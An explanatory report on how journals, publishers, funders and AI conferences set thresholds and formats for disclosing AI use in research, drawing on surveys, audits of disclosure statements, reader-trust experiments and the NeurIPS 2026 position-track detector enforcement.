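The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. In January, the committee added a section on AI and revised its guidance on scientific misconduct (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of AI by Authors*, part of the new section, tells journals to require authors to disclose whether they used AI-assisted technologies "in the production of submitted work". The cover letter and, where applicable, the appropriate section of the paper should describe how authors used them. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which contains the committee's general principles, adds that users should disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose".

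The AI section has no equivalent of "substantial" and no exemption for copy-editing. A researcher who asks a chatbot to correct the articles and prepositions in one paragraph has used it to produce the submitted work, and on a literal reading has to report it. ICLR tried this approach for its 2026 conference, and it has the same drawback for readers.

The ICMJE warns that failing to disclose AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". This is broader than the US federal definition of misconduct, so a journal could treat undisclosed chatbot use as misconduct when the author's university could not.

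Some journals require authors to disclose both kinds of use, but in different parts of the paper. The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of a journal at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia repeats much of the ICMJE's wording. Under this policy, authors describe help with writing in the acknowledgments and use the methods section to describe AI used for data collection, analysis or generating figures. Journal Metrics, a website about academic journals, attributes a similar division to the ICMJE's 2026 revision.

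This division helps readers assess the evidence, because they can look in the methods section and skip the note about grammar. It works less well for a paper's discussion section, where authors explain what their results mean, because a model that helps write that section may also help interpret the data.

### Publishers and the exemption for copy-editing

Large publishers have mostly tried to set the disclosure threshold above copy-editing. In 2023 their trade association, STM, recommended that authors need not disclose tools that only refine, correct or format a manuscript to make its language clearer. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) lists nine activities, including this exempt one. Its working group included staff from Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and IEEE.

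Of the nine activities, the exempt one covers spelling and grammar checkers applied to text "written primarily by humans". Drafting is a separate activity that includes generating text from a prompt and using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text". Translating the manuscript is also separate. STM's 2023 guidelines recommend prohibiting only one of the nine, presenting AI-generated content as original research data or results from other sources. STM leaves each publisher to decide which of the others to allow and what authors must disclose to editors and to readers of the published paper.

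STM classifies only the preparation of manuscripts and leaves the research process out of scope. To do that, it had to separate the two for several kinds of material:

| Material | Preparing the manuscript | Research, outside the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Summarising another publication's arguments for the paper | Analysing or summarising documents as part of the study |
| Foreign-language text | Translating the authors' draft | Translating source documents |
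| Data | Making reported data clearer or formatting it | Generating, correcting or editing data used in the study |
| Code | Making reported code more readable without altering its function | Generating new code or altering what existing code does |
| References | Finding related articles for the reference list | Finding publications useful to the research |

The distinction is unusually clear for code because authors can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and see whether the results differ. References are much harder to classify. A researcher may ask a model for related articles to cite, then read one and change the experiment because of it, so a request that began as help with the manuscript becomes help with the research.

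Publishers combine these ideas in different ways. Springer Nature exempts what it calls AI-assisted copy editing, which covers changes to human-written text for readability, style and grammar but not the autonomous creation of content. Elsevier asks for a declaration before the references when AI helped with the writing, and a description in the methods when AI was part of the research design. The fact sheet *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship* notes that *Science* and its sister journals expect authors to mention AI use in both the cover letter and the paper.

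Professional medical writers also have a version of the exemption. The *Checklist for Authors Using AI in Research and Manuscript Writing*, from the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals, has authors record the tool, its version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and the parts of the manuscript it affected. This goes in the acknowledgments, but authors can leave out basic tools for checking grammar, spelling and references. An author who follows the checklist could therefore disclose too little for a journal that applies the ICMJE's wording literally.

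### Grant applications

Any rule that separates writing from research is hard to apply to grant applications. An application contains few results, so reviewers mostly judge the hypothesis, the plan and the argument for them. If a model drafts the research strategy section, it may well have designed some of the research.

Under a notice that took effect on 25 September 2025, NIH does not consider applications to be the applicants' original ideas if they, or any of their sections, are "substantially developed by AI". The agency accepts that AI tools can help with limited aspects of an application. If it discovers a breach after making an award, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity and suspend or end the grant. The notice also limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, because some researchers had been submitting very large numbers.

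The word "substantially" has a different effect in the NIH notice than in the European guidelines, which let researchers carry on with a use they judged substantial as long as they described it. An NIH applicant who makes the same judgement cannot fix the problem by describing the use, because the NIH objects to the origin of the ideas. The notice does not define the word, so applicants are unsure how much drafting they can safely delegate.

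Australia's two main research funders, the Australian Research Council and the National Health and Medical Research Council, are more permissive. They let applicants use generative AI to draft, edit or organise ideas, according to Academic Jobs, a higher education jobs site. Applicants remain fully responsible for accuracy and originality, and people must verify all the content. The funders encourage applicants to mention AI help where this adds clarity but do not always require it. A model-drafted research plan that an NIH reviewer might reject as unoriginal could therefore be acceptable in Australia if the applicant had checked it and could defend it as original.

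### Proposals for a common threshold

An international group is trying to replace this mixture with one standard for research articles. Its consultation paper, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), has the support of STM, the International Science Council and the Committee on Publication Ethics. The second of three consultation rounds ran from July to October 2026, so the text is still a draft.

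Under the proposed threshold, authors would disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise has a substantive influence on the research or its reporting. An influence is substantive if another researcher in the discipline would reasonably need to know about it to understand how the research was done or to assess its reliability. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting are generally exempt if they do not affect the meaning. Authors who are unsure whether to disclose should do so.

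Weaver and colleagues add that delegating an expert's decision to a model counts as substantive use even if a researcher later verified the result. Several minor uses can also become substantive together. They considered a numerical threshold but rejected it because nobody has a clear way to calculate what proportion of a study came from AI. However, a qualitative threshold will vary between fields. In philosophy, for example, they say some researchers may regard language editing as substantive because the argument depends heavily on its wording.

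In *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication* (2025), the research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini propose sorting uses of AI into those that researchers must disclose, those they may disclose, and those they need not mention. They would require disclosure only when the use is both intentional and substantial. A use is intentional if the researcher used the tool for a specific purpose. It is substantial if it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports the study's conclusions, or directly affects the content of the work.

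The condition about intention deals with hidden AI, such as a spreadsheet that fills in missing values without its user knowing. But those values may be wrong, and a reader would want to know where they came from. The draft by Weaver and colleagues has no such condition, so authors would have to disclose the filled-in values once they found out about them.

### A model that cleans a dataset

Suppose researchers test a system on 1,000 benchmark questions and it answers 700 correctly, a score of 70%. They then ask a language model to remove questions with faulty answer keys. It deletes 100, including 80 that the system had been marked wrong on. The system now has 680 correct answers out of 900, or 75.6%. Every deletion may be justified, but the language model's decisions have raised the main result by more than five points.

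Both proposals require disclosure. The draft standard would require it even though the researchers checked the deletions afterwards, because they delegated the decision about which questions were faulty, which an expert would normally make. The case also meets Resnik and Hosseini's two conditions, since the researchers used the model deliberately and it changed the evidence for their conclusion. The European guidelines of May 2026 did not list data cleaning as an example of substantial use, but under them this cleaning belonged in the methods section because it shaped the results. The ICMJE's wording covers it regardless of how substantial it was.

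STM's classification does not cover the deleted questions, because correcting data used in a study is outside its scope. A publisher that based its whole policy on the nine activities could require a statement about a translated abstract but have no rule for deleting the questions.

The answer changes if the model only converts all the dates in a file to one format, because the draft standard would normally exempt that as formatting. But the researchers need to know that the model did nothing else. If it wrote a short script, they can read the script and run it again. If it rewrote the file row by row, it may have altered a value, and they would have to compare the old and new files before relying on the exemption.

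### A model that rewrites a discussion section

Suppose authors ask a chatbot to make their discussion section clearer, and it changes "The gain may come from the longer training run" to "The gain comes from the longer training run." The new sentence is shorter and reads better, but it turns a possible explanation into a finding.

Under the draft global standard, the authors could have left the request unreported if the chatbot had only polished the prose, but they should disclose it because the chatbot changed the interpretation. Whether the same instruction needs disclosure can therefore depend on the chatbot's output, and authors who do not compare the versions closely will not know whether to disclose it. The standard's list of 18 research tasks would not help readers either, because it puts editing and rewriting in a single category.

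Resnik and Hosseini's criteria give much the same result. A discussion section supports and elaborates on a study's conclusions, so a model that produces one has made a substantial contribution. If the model only rearranges sentences whose claims the authors had already written, it has arguably produced new wording but no new discussion. STM's boundary is easier to apply here because it depends on how much of the text is rewritten. A significant rewrite counts as drafting and is not exempt as language refinement, even if no claim changes. But the change to the sentence above was only a couple of words, and STM's test could easily miss it if the rest of the section stayed the same.

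A journal that follows the ICMJE would require disclosure in either case. If it also requires different uses to be disclosed in different places, the authors would probably report the rewrite as writing assistance in the acknowledgments, where readers looking for influences on the interpretation might miss it. The authors would do better to compare the two versions claim by claim and restore the word "may". If they keep the stronger claim, they need evidence for it, and a note that they used AI "to improve clarity" would misdescribe what the model did.

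## What disclosure statements require and what authors write

A threshold determines whether authors need to report their use of a language model, but not what they need to write about it. A disclosure statement is the passage or form in which authors say how they used AI tools. Under many rules, it could be either one sentence about grammar or a full page on how a model found a proof.

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), two researchers at the Indian Institute of Science, compared the disclosure rules with what authors do. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, they counted the disclosure policies of computer science conferences, surveyed researchers about what they want authors to disclose, and analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two recent conferences.

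### Rules with little guidance on content

Of the 65 leading conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked, 35 had a disclosure rule by May 2026. The share was similar in AI (7 of 13) and computer systems (17 of 29). Twenty-nine of the 35 conferences based their rule closely on a professional society's, and 21 of those used ACM's policy.

A conference that copies another organization's policy can end up with an outdated rule. SIGCOMM, ACM's networking conference, quoted ACM's 2023 wording and so asked authors to declare help with writing, which ACM no longer requires.

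Mohapatra and Pruthi complain that none of the main societies gives specific guidance on which details to include. This is a little unfair to IEEE, which lists some, but the criticism does apply to ACM's 2023 rule. The rule's sample sentence says that ChatGPT generated sections of the work, "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author could copy that sentence without telling readers whether the model had written the introduction or invented the data.

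### Which uses researchers want authors to disclose

In the survey, 109 computer science researchers rated 21 tasks, from formatting references to proposing hypotheses, on a scale from 1 (authors need not disclose a model's help with the task) to 5 (they always should). Respondents rated each task three times. The first time, they weren't told how much of the contribution, initiative and checking came from the author. They then rated the task for high human involvement, where the author does most of the work and checks the output closely, and for low involvement, where the model does most of the work and the author checks loosely.

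That makes 63 ratings per person, and they are not independent, because somebody who favours disclosure will tend to score everything high. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which treats each rating as the sum of a common baseline, an amount for the task, an amount for the level of human involvement, an amount for the respondent's general strictness, and an error. Because strictness has its own term, differences between strict and lenient people do not make the estimates for tasks and involvement less precise.

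The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed". Respondents rated generating synthetic data 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, but creating or editing code only 2.96. They rated finding relevant literature 2.46, and editing a paper for readability also scored below 2.5. In general, they thought disclosure was more necessary for help with research than for help with writing. Translating a paper was an exception at 3.31, and Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a model can introduce subtle errors into a translation.

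Low human involvement raised the ratings by 0.49 points on average, and high involvement lowered them by 0.44. These shifts are large enough to change the order of the tasks. Based on the average ratings, a hypothesis that the author closely supervised would be rated about 3.1, and code that a model mostly wrote on its own about 3.4. A list of tasks cannot reflect how involved the author was. ICLR's 2027 rules require authors to report help with the hypothesis however closely they supervised it, but may only recommend reporting the code.

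The model applies the same two shifts to every task, so it doesn't show how the effect of human involvement differs between stages of research. In data analysis, the median rating rose by one point when human involvement was low and fell by less than half a point when it was high. For generating ideas and designing research, high involvement had the larger effect. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that respondents fear undetected errors in an analysis, whereas for ideas they mainly want to know that a person remained in charge.

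The respondents were mostly young academics, with an average age under 27. Of the 109, 70 had at most three years of research experience, and just over half had reviewed papers for less than a year. Senior reviewers might well give different ratings. The respondents were also volunteers, many of whom Mohapatra and Pruthi had reached through professional networks and mailing lists, so they probably cared more about disclosure than most researchers do.

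### What authors wrote at ICLR and EMNLP

Mohapatra and Pruthi then looked for disclosure statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and 3,216 papers accepted for EMNLP 2025, one of ACL's conferences on natural language processing. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to search the papers and EMNLP's submission checklists and to label the contents of the statements. It found statements for 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. The table compares the survey ratings with the share of statements that mention each task.

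| Task | Survey rating | ICLR 2026 statements | EMNLP 2025 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the paper | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Authors mostly disclosed the use that survey respondents cared about least. Authors at ICLR had good reason to disclose it, because the 2026 rule covered "any use". So the mismatch is at least partly between what respondents cared about and what the rule covered.

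In the survey, 71% of respondents wanted authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work. Only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements did so. The omission probably matters little in practice, since both conferences hold authors responsible anyway. EMNLP authors could also disclose in the checklist, which may be why 91% of their statements were one or two sentences long.

More worryingly, 95 ICLR submissions contained an identical statement. According to the statement, a language model had helped refine the language but had no part in the ideas, methodology or experimental design, and the authors took full responsibility. It included everything the survey respondents expected. The repetition was not explained by the papers having authors in common, and an AI detector flagged the text as generated, so some authors may have had a chatbot write their disclosure. The statement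 could still be true of all 95 papers, but its detailed denials are less convincing when nobody wrote them with the particular paper in mind.

The audit probably understates research use. For ICLR papers, Mohapatra and Pruthi instructed Gemini to find a dedicated statement about preparing the manuscript and to ignore any mention of a model in the methods, experiments or results. If a paper describes its model-generated training data in the experiments section but mentions only grammar in its closing statement, the audit counts only the grammar. Similarly, the closing statement in Mohapatra and Pruthi's own paper reports that they used Claude Code for some of the software, but only the main text mentions that they used Gemini to label thousands of statements.

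On 100 statements that three researchers had also labelled, Gemini scored 90.6% for tasks and 96.5% for details such as responsibility, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. Its errors hardly affect the figure for editing, but they could noticeably change the figures for rare tasks, such as the 2.1% for synthetic data, which represents only about 260 ICLR statements.

The audit also cannot measure concealment, because there is no record of how authors actually used language models. If 300 ICLR teams had a model generate synthetic data, almost all of them disclosed it, but if 3,000 did, fewer than one in ten disclosed it. The 36% of ICLR papers with no statement are also ambiguous, since their authors either used no language model or broke the rule.

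### The ICLR 2027 template

Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend that conferences use survey ratings to set the disclosure requirement for each task. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks rated 3.5 or higher, recommended for those from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional for the rest. It would be mandatory for only three of the 21 tasks: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical frameworks and proposing hypotheses. Proposing hypotheses was rated 3.54, so a slightly different group of respondents could have moved it into the recommended group.

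They also wrote a template for the statement, and ICLR's template for its 2027 conference is very similar. In both, authors first list the top-category tasks for which they used AI, then those for which they did not, then those that do not apply to their paper. They then list the less important uses, describe how they checked the output, and add a sentence accepting responsibility. The examples of checking match almost word for word. One is a manual literature survey to make sure that a model's ideas are not plagiarised, and the other is having two authors test generated code.

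The task lists also overlap heavily. ICLR's list includes 20 of the study's 21 tasks, often in the same words, but its disclosure rules are stricter. ICLR has no optional category, so it recommends disclosure even when a model suggests a title. It also requires disclosure for four tasks where the study's cut-offs would only recommend it: designing methodology, translating, cleaning data and qualitative analysis. Survey respondents still rated these four significantly above the median task. ICLR also requires disclosure for work the survey did not cover, such as proofs.

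ICLR does not name a source for its template. It announced the 2027 author guides on 28 July 2026, and the study came out in August, so the dates do not show whether one drew on the other. Mohapatra and Pruthi adapted their tasks from an earlier survey by Andersen and colleagues, which might explain the shared task names but probably not the shared examples.

Survey respondents thought a list of tasks for which authors had not used AI was the least necessary detail, yet both templates include one for the top category. With this list, authors who want to hide that a model proposed their hypothesis have to write that no model did, which is harder to excuse as an oversight than leaving the information out.

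Neither template has a place for the model's name, and fewer than half of the respondents wanted it disclosed. Leaving it out makes sense for grammar correction, where one commercial model does much the same job as another, but anyone recreating a synthetic dataset needs to know which model produced it. ICLR tells authors they need not follow the template exactly, so they can add the name.

Mohapatra and Pruthi think the lack of a common format partly causes empty statements. But a template could also make empty statements harder to spot. Two honest teams that used models only for code and editing would fill it in almost identically, so repeated wording would no longer be suspicious. The most informative part would then be the account of how the authors checked the output, because they would have to write it themselves.

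### Journal papers and mathematics preprints

The best-known figure for disclosure in journals is far lower than the ICLR and EMNLP figures. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76, about 0.1%, disclosing AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. About 70% of the 5,114 journals in their wider study had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure.

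To estimate the amount of AI writing, He and Bu compared the adjectives in abstracts with those typical of human and generated text. This method gives a proportion for a large group of papers but cannot identify which papers contain AI writing. The estimate for early 2025 was roughly 17%, about 40 times the disclosure rate.

He and Bu could not distinguish polishing from drafting, and many publishers exempt copy-editing. Their method can also misclassify formulaic or non-native English as generated text, and they could not see what authors had disclosed in cover letters or submission forms. Their results therefore don't show that 39 authors broke the rules for every one who complied. They deliberately excluded research use, so the 76 papers don't show how often authors disclose hypotheses or code that came from a model.

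He and Bu's results still give little reason to think the policies worked. AI writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy, about what one would expect if the policies made no difference, though the comparison is rough because journals vary in size. The authors add that some policies may have been too recent to affect papers already in progress.

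Disclosure rates are higher in studies of what authors tell journals at submission. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a reply to a reader's letter, reports a rate of up to 6% for the JAMA Network's medical journals and 5.7% for 49 BMJ Group journals in 2024. In a 2026 survey, about a third of researchers said they had never disclosed their use of AI in a publication, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026).

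Mathematicians now disclose much more AI use, most of it in research. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory for five days in September 2026. Of the 152 papers, 85 (56%) had no statement and 53 (35%) reported using AI for the mathematics. Another eight mentioned using AI only for language, typesetting or figures, and six stated that the authors had used no AI.

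Among the mathematicians who wrote a statement, about four in five reported help with the research, while ICLR authors mostly reported editing. Part of the difference may come from how the statements were counted, since De Bie read them himself and did not restrict the search to manuscript preparation. The preprints are also about a year newer than the ICLR submissions, and models became much better at proofs in that time. De Bie's sample covers only two fields and one week, and he suspects the real share of mathematical use is higher than 35%.

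He also emailed the authors and asked them to add a statement or improve the one they had. Several of the 33 who had replied so far promised to add one. De Bie advises authors to name the model, the section or lemma it helped with, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review. He warns that "proofreading" is ambiguous in mathematics because it can mean correcting the English or checking the proof. He also wants authors to disclose any funding or priority access they received from AI companies.

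### How readers react

Authors may not disclose that they used a language model because they expect readers to trust them less, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether readers do. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with relevant training three versions of abstracts from machine learning papers: the original, one edited by a small language model, and one the model had written from the rest of the paper. About half the readers knew which version they were reading. The others had to guess, and were right in 35 of 98 cases, no better than chance.

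Readers rated their trust on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who had to guess were roughly neutral about all three versions. Those who knew gave average ratings of 0.83 to the edited abstracts, 0.78 to the originals and 0.54 to the generated ones, all significantly above neutral. When readers then saw the three versions side by side, 55% of the informed group preferred the edited one, while the guessers had no clear favourite. In their comments, the guessers looked for signs of a machine, while the informed readers paid more attention to evidence and clarity.

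Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness itself increases trust. The evidence is weak for the wholly generated abstracts, whose estimated rating rose only from 0.51 among guessers to 0.54 among informed readers. The experiment also favored disclosure more than a real submission would. The labels came from the researchers, so readers had no reason to doubt them, and a label could also reassure readers that a person had written the abstract. An author's own statement may be less convincing. The experiment covered only abstracts, so it does not show how a reviewer would react to learning that a model had proposed the hypothesis.

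Most of the evidence from other fields is less encouraging. Akpinar and colleagues cite work by Schilke and Reimann, who found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed version. If reviewers react in the same way, authors who give the most useful information will lose the most trust. But the news readers checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure, and conference organizers might welcome the same from reviewers.

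### The case for detailed disclosure

In *On AI Disclosures*, William Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that conferences and journals in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosure. He draws on his experience reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obviously bad, but the others took more effort to detect. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

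Models generated the whole of another submission, and its authors admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether the paper could get past reviewers, and they intended to use the reviews to train their system.

SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer considers its rule too vague to be useful. He says that offenders were rarely punished and that only a few of the honest authors gave enough detail to help reviewers. He wants researchers to treat disclosure as part of the research, not an extra chore. His essay includes a disclosure that names the model he used and lists what he used it for, including finding words he could describe but not remember.

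Kretschmer's experience is better evidence for requiring more detail in disclosures than for making disclosure mandatory. A longer form will not stop people from submitting papers they have not read, and he does not expect disclosure to solve everything. But more detail could help when authors are honest. SODA's reviewers do not have to read past the first ten pages, so if authors disclosed that a model wrote the proofs in the later pages, reviewers would know where to look.

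In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts calls for a full methods section, which could easily fill a page. On this view, a sentence saying that a model proved three lemmas only assigns credit. Mathematicians traditionally left out their methods because they all worked in much the same way, but working with a model is a new method and readers need to know how it went.

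Disclosure can also protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a statement made at submission could help an author whom a conference later accuses because an AI detector made a mistake. The statement would be weak evidence on its own, since a guilty author could have written the same thing, but a specific one supported by chat logs would be more persuasive.

### The case against a mandate

There is no agreement yet that disclosure should be mandatory. The consultation on a global reporting standard asked researchers whether a "non-empty" disclosure should be mandatory, and the International Science Council (2026) listed the question as still open.

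Stigma is a common objection to disclosure. He and Bu suggest that authors fear harsher reviews and damage to their reputation, and the headline of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) repeats that explanation. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) reports that many researchers see AI writing as similar to plagiarism. Its writer, who owns an author-services company, describes a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts, even though many journals would have allowed these customers to declare the use.

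The rules rarely specify what reviewers should do with a disclosure. Li (2026) objects in *AI Disclosure Without Protection* that authors have detailed duties while reviewers are left to their own judgement. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) expects reviewers to distrust authors who admit using AI and to suspect that those who deny it are lying. Akpinar and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because readers who had to guess whether a model had helped thought it probably had, for all three kinds of abstract.

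More precise statements might reduce the stigma. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) advises mathematicians against a blanket "we used AI", which can suggest that the model contributed to the ideas even when its use was small. It recommends a plain acknowledgment, with a more specific sentence only when the model contributed something that raises the question of credit. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes a critic named Glynn, who would instead have publishers stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends. That would produce many more trivial statements, but readers could no longer treat a disclosure as a sign of an unusual paper. At ICLR 2026, where the rule covered every use, most authors already wrote a statement.

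Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that authors who disclose using a model for translation may reveal that they are not native English speakers, and that reviewers may hold this against them. They suggest hiding disclosures about language support until the review is over. ICLR makes the problem worse by requiring authors to disclose translation in the paper itself. It could ask about translation only in the submission form and hide the answer from reviewers, while still showing them what a model contributed to the research.

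Turner also thinks a disclosure mandate cannot be enforced. Even a perfect detector could not tell whether an author took the argument from a model and then wrote every sentence themselves. Dishonest authors can leave the box empty, so only honest ones have to explain themselves. He requires disclosure from his own students but is increasingly unsure how much he learns from it. The 95 identical statements suggest that even authors who comply may reveal very little.

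Some critics think that only the quality of the result should matter. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* points out that a statement that ChatGPT was used to improve the writing could mean it removed typos or rewrote every sentence, and doesn't help anyone judge the science. It argues that if authors have tested, reviewed and archived their code, it shouldn't matter who typed the first draft. Turner reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* doesn't require AI disclosures because authors are responsible for what they publish and reviewers have to check the evidence anyway. The journal still expects authors to describe in the methods any AI they used to conduct the research.

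This is a good argument against disclosure statements about polishing. It is less persuasive when a model helped with the research, because it assumes that reviewers can judge the result by looking at it. Reviewers cannot rerun every experiment or check every line of a long proof, so they have to choose what to check. The experts who praised the SODA paper with the empty proofs were judging it on its merits, but they had read only the opening pages.

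## Requiring human-written text: the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track

The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, unlike the main track, restricted the use of AI for writing but left authors free to use it in their research. Papers had to be "substantially written by human authors", who could use AI in the writing only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI tools and attest that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS (2026) wanted positions that were well argued and backed by evidence.

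Read literally, the rule lets authors ask a model for a thesis and its main arguments if they write the text themselves, but forbids an author who worked out every argument alone from having a model write the paragraphs. This is odd for a position paper, since its main contribution is its argument.

### Why the chairs limited AI writing

According to NeurIPS, the track's chairs worried about the work of checking generated text, which is often polished but can depart from what the authors meant. Somebody has to confirm that the authors would defend each claim, and authors who submit the text unchecked leave that work to reviewers. The chairs also worried about credit, because even when the text makes sense, readers can't tell whose ideas it contains.

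The chairs accepted that some authors verify every line and use a model only to rephrase their own ideas. But reviewers cannot distinguish such a paper from one that nobody checked. The chairs did not want to rely on what authors declared because so many submissions seemed to break the rule.

Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes the same burden at journals. In two months, three reputable journals asked him to review papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three required disclosure of AI use, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete, and the editors told him they would not act on his concerns. He relied on his own reading rather than a detector, so his cases are examples of the problem and do not measure its extent.

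The rule deals better with the effort of checking than with credit. Writers must at least consider each sentence they write, but they can retell a model's argument in their own words, take credit for it and still comply.

### How Pangram scores a paper

To enforce the rule, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains generated text, and flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows, so 18 flags would give it a score of 90%. A paper can score 100% even if a model didn't write every word.

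On the first run, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high, because earlier audits had put Pangram's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, below 0.1%. They compared the results with papers from other venues and years:

| Papers | Score of 100% | At least 90% | At least 50% | Papers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
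| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2025 | None | 1% | 1% | 204 |
| FAccT, 2022 | None | None | None | 159 |

FAccT is ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and its papers often resemble position papers. Its 2022 papers came out before ChatGPT, so any flags would have been false positives. None of them scored 50% or higher, so the style of position papers is unlikely to explain the 2026 scores. The comparison with FAccT's 2025 papers is weaker evidence, because those papers had already passed review and the NeurIPS submissions had not. The chairs concluded that AI writing had grown across NeurIPS and that something about the position track attracted more of it.

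Pangram's own analysis of ICLR 2026 found that 9% of submissions had more than 50% AI content. It may have measured this slightly differently, but 9% is far below 70.5%.

A window of 300 words can contain two paragraphs by the author and one by a model, and a flag covers all three. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. Smaller windows locate generated text more precisely but give the detector less text to judge, so the chairs tested each size on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, the average fell to 91%, and only seven of the ten reached 90%, though all ten reached 70%. With 50-word windows, the average was 61.8% and none reached 90%.

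The chairs chose 100 words. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% (about 414 papers) to 12.7% (about 123). So roughly 70% of the high-scoring submissions dropped below 90%, compared with three of the ten ChatGPT papers. That suggests many of the submissions were mixtures of human and generated text, although ten papers from one chatbot are a small sample for comparison.

### The tests on ten passages

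The chairs also tested whether Pangram would flag authors who had followed the rule. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and used GPT-5.5 to alter or replace it in various ways.

| Chairs' view of the use | Uses they tested |
|---|---|
| Clearly permitted | Proofreading; light copy-editing |
| Borderline, but permitted | Heavy line editing; reorganising paragraphs or the argument; several rounds of human and AI revision; translation |
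| Clearly forbidden | Writing a passage from a one-sentence plan; changing claims or reasoning; writing a new passage from a topic or examples; making minor human edits to a generated passage |

Pangram flagged the forbidden uses but none of the permitted edits, even those that changed the wording substantially. In another test, the chairs cut a passage short and the model completed it. Pangram never flagged a passage when the model had written 20% or less of it.

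Ten passages are too few to rule out a serious error rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of all lightly edited passages, a sample of ten would still have about a 5% chance of containing no flags. The chairs acknowledge the small sample but still take the results to suggest that papers with very high scores broke the rule.

The list of uses also clarified the rule after authors had submitted their papers. An author who had read only that AI was for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes" would probably not have guessed that the chairs would tolerate using a model to translate or reorganise a paper.

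### 178 rejections and 123 requests for evidence

The chairs combined the scores with authors' declarations and their other submissions:

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection | At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another desk-rejected paper | 79 |
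| Desk rejection | At least 50% | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |
| Request for evidence | 80% to below 90% | None | 123 |

That made 178 desk rejections (18.4% of submissions), with no appeal under normal circumstances, and 123 requests for evidence (12.7%).

These counts do not clearly match the scores NeurIPS published in the same post. With 100-word windows, 12.7% of submissions, or about 123 papers, scored at least 90%, but the decisions list only 77 at that level. The numbers would fit if the chairs counted the other 46 or so in the rows with further conditions, but those papers needed no further condition to be rejected. The figures 12.7% and 123 are also given for the papers that could appeal, which supposedly scored between 80% and 90%. NeurIPS does not explain this match, which may be a coincidence or a slip.

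The thresholds were lenient in one respect. Pangram flagged at least half of the smaller windows in about 604 submissions, but the chairs acted against 301, leaving roughly 300 without any penalty under the rule.

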